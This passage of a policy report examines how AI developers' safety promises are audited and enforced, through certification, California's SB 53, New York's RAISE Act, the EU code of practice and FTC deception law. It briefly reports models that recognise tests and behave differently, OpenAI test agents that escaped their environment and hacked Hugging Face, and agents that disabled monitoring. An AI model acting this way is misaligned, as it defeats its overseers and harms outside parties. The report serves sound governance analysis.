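Thorough auditors can find out whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether it left out bad results, who approved a release and whether the safeguards it describes are in use. Even they find it far harder to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out, and some models recognise tests and behave differently. Access to a company's records lets auditors check what the company did, but only partly helps them establish what a model cannot do. Someone other than the auditors also has to decide how much risk is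 acceptable before they can report whether a company has exceeded that limit.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places certification last, after laws, standards, assessment procedures and measuring tools. Several of these layers already exist for fairness. For AI incident reporting, Agarwal and Nene found that most countries lacked legal duties, agreed categories, standard procedures and certification. Catastrophic risk from frontier models is closer to the case of incident reporting. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, but no agreed standard defines how well a filter against biological misuse must work.

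Governments have begun to experiment with independent verifiers. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which these verifiers will assess whether AI systems meet goals set by the state. The programme gives them an outside definition of what to check, which AVERI's levels do not provide.

### Whether buyers ask for certificates

SOC 2 is the best precedent for a voluntary certificate that became hard to avoid. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how large companies began to demand independent evidence of security before signing with a supplier. Software companies without SOC 2 lost contracts.

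The sellers of AI certificates expect the same to happen. Schellman says that every buyer now makes its own risk assessment, which slows purchases, so a single accepted certificate could save buyers and sellers time. AIUC says that more than 95% of companies' AI pilot projects never reach full use, and that legal and security worries are among the main reasons. It gives no source for the figure and has a commercial interest in this explanation.

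The list of early AIUC-1 holders is better evidence of demand, though it comes from a narrow market. Fieldguide and BlackLine sell to auditors and finance departments, and KPMG is an audit firm. People in that trade know what an attestation is, and their professional duties lead them to ask for one. They also have a financial interest in the market for certificates. Fieldguide's software now supports AIUC-1 audits, and KPMG and its competitors could earn fees by carrying them out.

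Demand is less certain elsewhere. Zeltser writes that the clearest reason to get AIUC-1 would be that buyers ask for it. He suggests that companies without such buyers might still use it to build trust early. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that price, convenience, speed and brand still decide many purchases, and they recommend writing certificates into procurement rules and insurers' pricing. Frontier developers face even less of this pressure, because a buyer who needs one of the few best models cannot easily insist on a certificate that none of their developers holds.

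Strong demand could also weaken the audits. Once customers required SOC 2 reports, some auditors competed by promising "fast and easy" reports. Zeltser says this has threatened the reports' credibility. The Cloud Security Alliance already presents AIUC-1 as a "streamlined" process. If buyers start requiring the certificate, applicants will have a stronger reason to look for the least demanding auditor on AIUC's list.

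## Public promises with legal force: California, the European Union and the FTC

Customers rarely punish a frontier developer for lacking a certificate, but since January 2026 California's attorney general has been able to sue the largest developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. The European Union and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce some of the promises in those frameworks in other ways.

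### What SB 53 makes binding

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) mainly concerns "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that earned, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally, and comply with it;
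- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a report before or at the release of each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets;
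- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger to the attorney general.

If the law had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have broken the third rule by publishing the model's card 22 days after release. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google would have struggled to claim that exemption for a free product open to everyone.

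SB 53 lets companies decide what to promise. A company's framework must describe its approach to outside assessment, but it could say that the company hires assessors when it sees fit. The law also allows a company to withdraw a promise. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It published the new policy with its reasons, as the law requires.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in that much in about 18 minutes. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. An earlier version, which the California Assembly analysed, would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell,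 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

In the rule *G* > *p* × *L*, such a fine adds almost nothing to *L*, the loss from exposure. The law does more to raise *p*, the chance of exposure, because employees can report a breach and a company that lies about one commits a second violation. But the incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The public will get only anonymised yearly totals of incidents, starting in 2027, which customers cannot use to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

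*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this design as a way to gather evidence. It argues that acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people unprotected, so the state should let companies design their own safeguards and then check their claims about them. The checking is less developed, and the paper recommends that California strengthen it.

### Two early tests of the law

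The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, the watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. If a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, the framework requires special safeguards against it deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had rated this model's cybersecurity risk as high but, according to the group, released it without those safeguards.

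OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had resolved the ambiguity in its own favour by stating that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods. The company complied if this was a clarification, but if it was a material change, SB 53 required a published justification. The good-faith exception covers only misleading statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

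The second test came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and hacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

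*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers that gap a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wants California to make it stricter.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

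| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the state's financial regulator, which also publishes yearly reports |

The most important difference may be the supervisor, since a financial regulator is used to examining reluctant companies. Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the three states' shared approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

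### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce its risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

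The Act states these duties broadly, and a code of practice written by independent experts fills in the details. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and about two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers had not signed either.

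The European Commission, which enforces these rules, offers signatories a simpler way to prove that they comply. It mainly checks whether they follow the code. It can still penalise them, but it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Other developers have to show by their own means that they meet the same duties under the Act, and can expect more requests for information. xAI, for example, has to show how it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

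For the first year the Commission could not impose fines, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

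For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million. In the earlier example, a developer would gain $300 million by skipping eight weeks of tests. Even if no customers left, a $900 million fine would make skipping the tests unprofitable if the chance of being caught and fully punished were above one in three. A $1 million penalty would be too small to do this even if punishment were certain.

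The European rules also depend less on public opinion. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only summaries. The office can therefore check promises against evidence that has not been available for any scorecard.

The EU no longer relies on promises to prevent one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated sexual images of children. A developer that offers such a tool in Europe now breaks the law whatever its policy, whereas X decided for itself which images to block, and where, after the outcry over Grok in January. The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so companies cannot be sure that a legal deadline will hold.

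### When a broken promise is deception

The FTC needs no special AI law to act on a safety promise. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and under the agency's 1983 policy statement a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A claim, an omission or some other conduct is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead customers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
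3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive. If a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release and then skips the tests for one, the first two conditions for deception are easy to meet. The third, materiality, is harder to show for a safety framework, because few subscribers read it, although a business customer may well have relied on it. A claim such as "Safety is at the heart of our work" is too vague to be false. It is also hard to accuse a company of deception if it openly withdraws a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did.

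Privacy policies are the closest precedent. For years the FTC has treated them as claims a company must live up to. Its first case against a company usually ends in an order, and large penalties come only if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to an order over its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The inquiry had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models. The FTC has not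 accused either company of deception.

States have similar laws, and on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during tests, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

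Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices in question. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. Those reports could also help Bonta, who cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A company that discloses nothing may therefore be harder to sue.

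A state suit can cost a company far more than an SB 53 penalty. KPBS's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had designed its products to addict children. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT.

### Protection in court for certified developers

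A state could also reward careful developers, as the first version of California's SB 813 proposed in March 2025. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence against the victim's claim, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that government agencies cannot keep up with AI and that independent experts could update their standards much faster. Protection in court would give companies a reason to submit to those standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

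The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that liability makes companies careful. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on a safeguard that would prevent $12 million in expected injuries. The safeguard saves the developer a net $7 million if it has to compensate the victims, but loses it $5 million if its certificate blocks their claims. The committee gave the example of a company that notices a fault in its certified self-driving cars and keeps them on the road. Under the bill, the family of a pedestrian killed by one of the cars could not have sued for negligence.

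The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, as TRUSTe was under pressure to do. Trial lawyers added that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard. Business groups opposed the bill for different reasons. TechNet, a trade association, wanted California to use established bodies such as ISO.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who proposed the bill, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Later amendments removed the presumption too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations", which developers may choose to hire. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant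 to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Little of the original reward remains. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But the framework's text does not specify whether an audit helps the company or the victim, and a victim's lawyer could use one that found a fault the company never fixed. A careless company therefore has some reason to avoid an audit, so having one would be a better sign that a company is careful than it would have been under the first version.

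A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of auditors of AI systems and bars them from auditing a company in which they have a financial interest. From 2029, anyone carrying out audits needed to comply with state law must register first. Verification organisations may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

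Anthropic supported both laws. BSA, which represents software companies, argued that the state should first decide where independent verification is needed, and that official auditors would create an expectation that everyone use them.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the deadline for the designation criteria forward to May 2027. It also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies, having them check companies' safety frameworks, and extending incident reports to cases where a developer loses control of a model. These measures would fill several of the gaps in SB 53.

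### Do companies promise less once promises bind?

A company that can be punished for breaking a promise has a reason to word it loosely. Suppose that a promise of eight weeks of outside testing earns a developer $50 million a year in trust, and a promise of "appropriate" testing earns $40 million. The developer sees a 10% chance each year that it will break the precise promise and have to pay for it. If the payment is $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000 a year and the precise promise is worth more. If the payment is $200 million, the expected cost is $20 million a year and the vague promise is worth more. The two are worth the same when the payment is $100 million. By this reasoning, SB 53's small penalties give companies little reason to weaken their frameworks, while large consumer protection suits give them a strong one.

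The dates fit only partly with the idea that law made the promises weaker.

| Date | Law | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | Anthropic widens the exception to its promise to pause |
| February 2025 | | Google DeepMind presents some safeguards as recommendations to the industry |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival is less careful |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice | |
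| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause |

Three of the four changes came before either the code or SB 53 was final, so competition is the more likely cause. But companies could see regulation coming. The AI Act had been in force since August 2024, and California's legislature had passed a stricter bill that summer, which Newsom vetoed.

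Anthropic's 2026 policy is the best candidate for a case in which the law changed a company's promises. The company turned commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. A lawyer worried about SB 53 would probably have advised this, because a company cannot fail to comply with a recommendation to others. But Anthropic did not give liability as a reason, and its argument about rivals would have led to much the same text.

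The laws have also made some companies promise more. Meta and four others published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and SB 53 now requires the large developers it covers to address the risks of using their models internally. The law may therefore strengthen the weakest frameworks while making the strongest more cautious. A company covered by it can still be vague, but it cannot stay silent, as it could if only the rules on deception applied.

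The European code leaves less room for this because its signatories do not write it. A company that finds a commitment too strict cannot reword it. It can only refuse to sign the chapter, as Meta and xAI did, and then has to meet the Act's duties without the code's help.
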